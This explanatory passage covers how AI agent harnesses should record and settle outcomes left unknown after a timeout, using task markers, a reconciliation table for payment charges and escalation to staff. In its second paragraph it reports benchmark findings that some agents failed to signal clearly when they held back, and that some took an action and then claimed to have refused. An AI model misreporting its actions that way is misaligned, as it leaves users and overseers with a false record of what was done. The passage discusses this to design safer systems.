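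Software can lose the fact that an outcome is unknown before the model writes its report. In the wrapper by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, the published algorithm returns a plain failure if the check's result is still unknown when the attempts run out. A harness should report "unknown" to the model as a separate result from success or failure.

Models also don't always tell the user clearly what they did or didn't do. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. In 18% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it did so without clearly refusing or asking, so the user had no signal to act on. In another 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have refused.

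Models were no better at holding back when the task would change something than when it only asked for information. These figures are only a rough guide to how agents handle an unknown outcome today, because the tasks involved missing details, failed tools and similar problems, and newer models have come out since.

### How a later run or a person settles the outcome

The next run should first check what already exists at the service instead of repeating the plan. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend that an agent put a marker that identifies the task and the exact content in everything it creates. For example, an agent that opens a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) can hide the marker in the pull request's description. A later run searches for the marker and compares the details before treating the pull request as its own.

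Matching on a title is riskier, since a colleague's draft or last week's abandoned attempt may have the same title. For a charge, the marker could be the invoice number in a metadata field, and the agent could also compare the customer and the amount.

| What the later run finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| No charge for invoice 1042 | Charge the customer only if the chosen retry rule allows it; otherwise wait or ask |
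| One charge with the right customer and amount | Save its ID, mark the invoice as paid and send the receipt |
| One charge with a different amount | Stop and ask a person |
| Two matching charges | Keep one, save both IDs and refund the other |

The slides give firmer advice for the first row, which is to create the object whenever the search finds nothing. They say this produces exactly one pull request wherever the last attempt broke off. That fails if the original request is still in flight or the search lags. But the advice is much safer for a run that starts the next morning than for one 30 seconds after a timeout, because the request has had all night to finish and the search to catch up.

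The run should write what it found to disk. This record, called a receipt in the slides, contains the marker, the object's number, the details that matched and the time. Later runs should still check the service, because someone may have refunded the charge or closed the pull request since.

A person will need to resolve some cases. Gr4vy recommends running a regular report of all transactions whose outcome has been unknown for more than 24 hours, and opening a support ticket for each with the shop's own identifier, the amount and the time the transaction was created. The time helps distinguish two attempts at one order, which can share an identifier and an amount. An agent's final report should include all three so that an employee can open the ticket without searching the logs.

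The case stays open until someone has confirmed the outcome, even if the agent's task ended days ago. When it closes, the harness should record whether the original request took effect and, if so, how late, because a business needs these records to estimate *p* for the next timeout.
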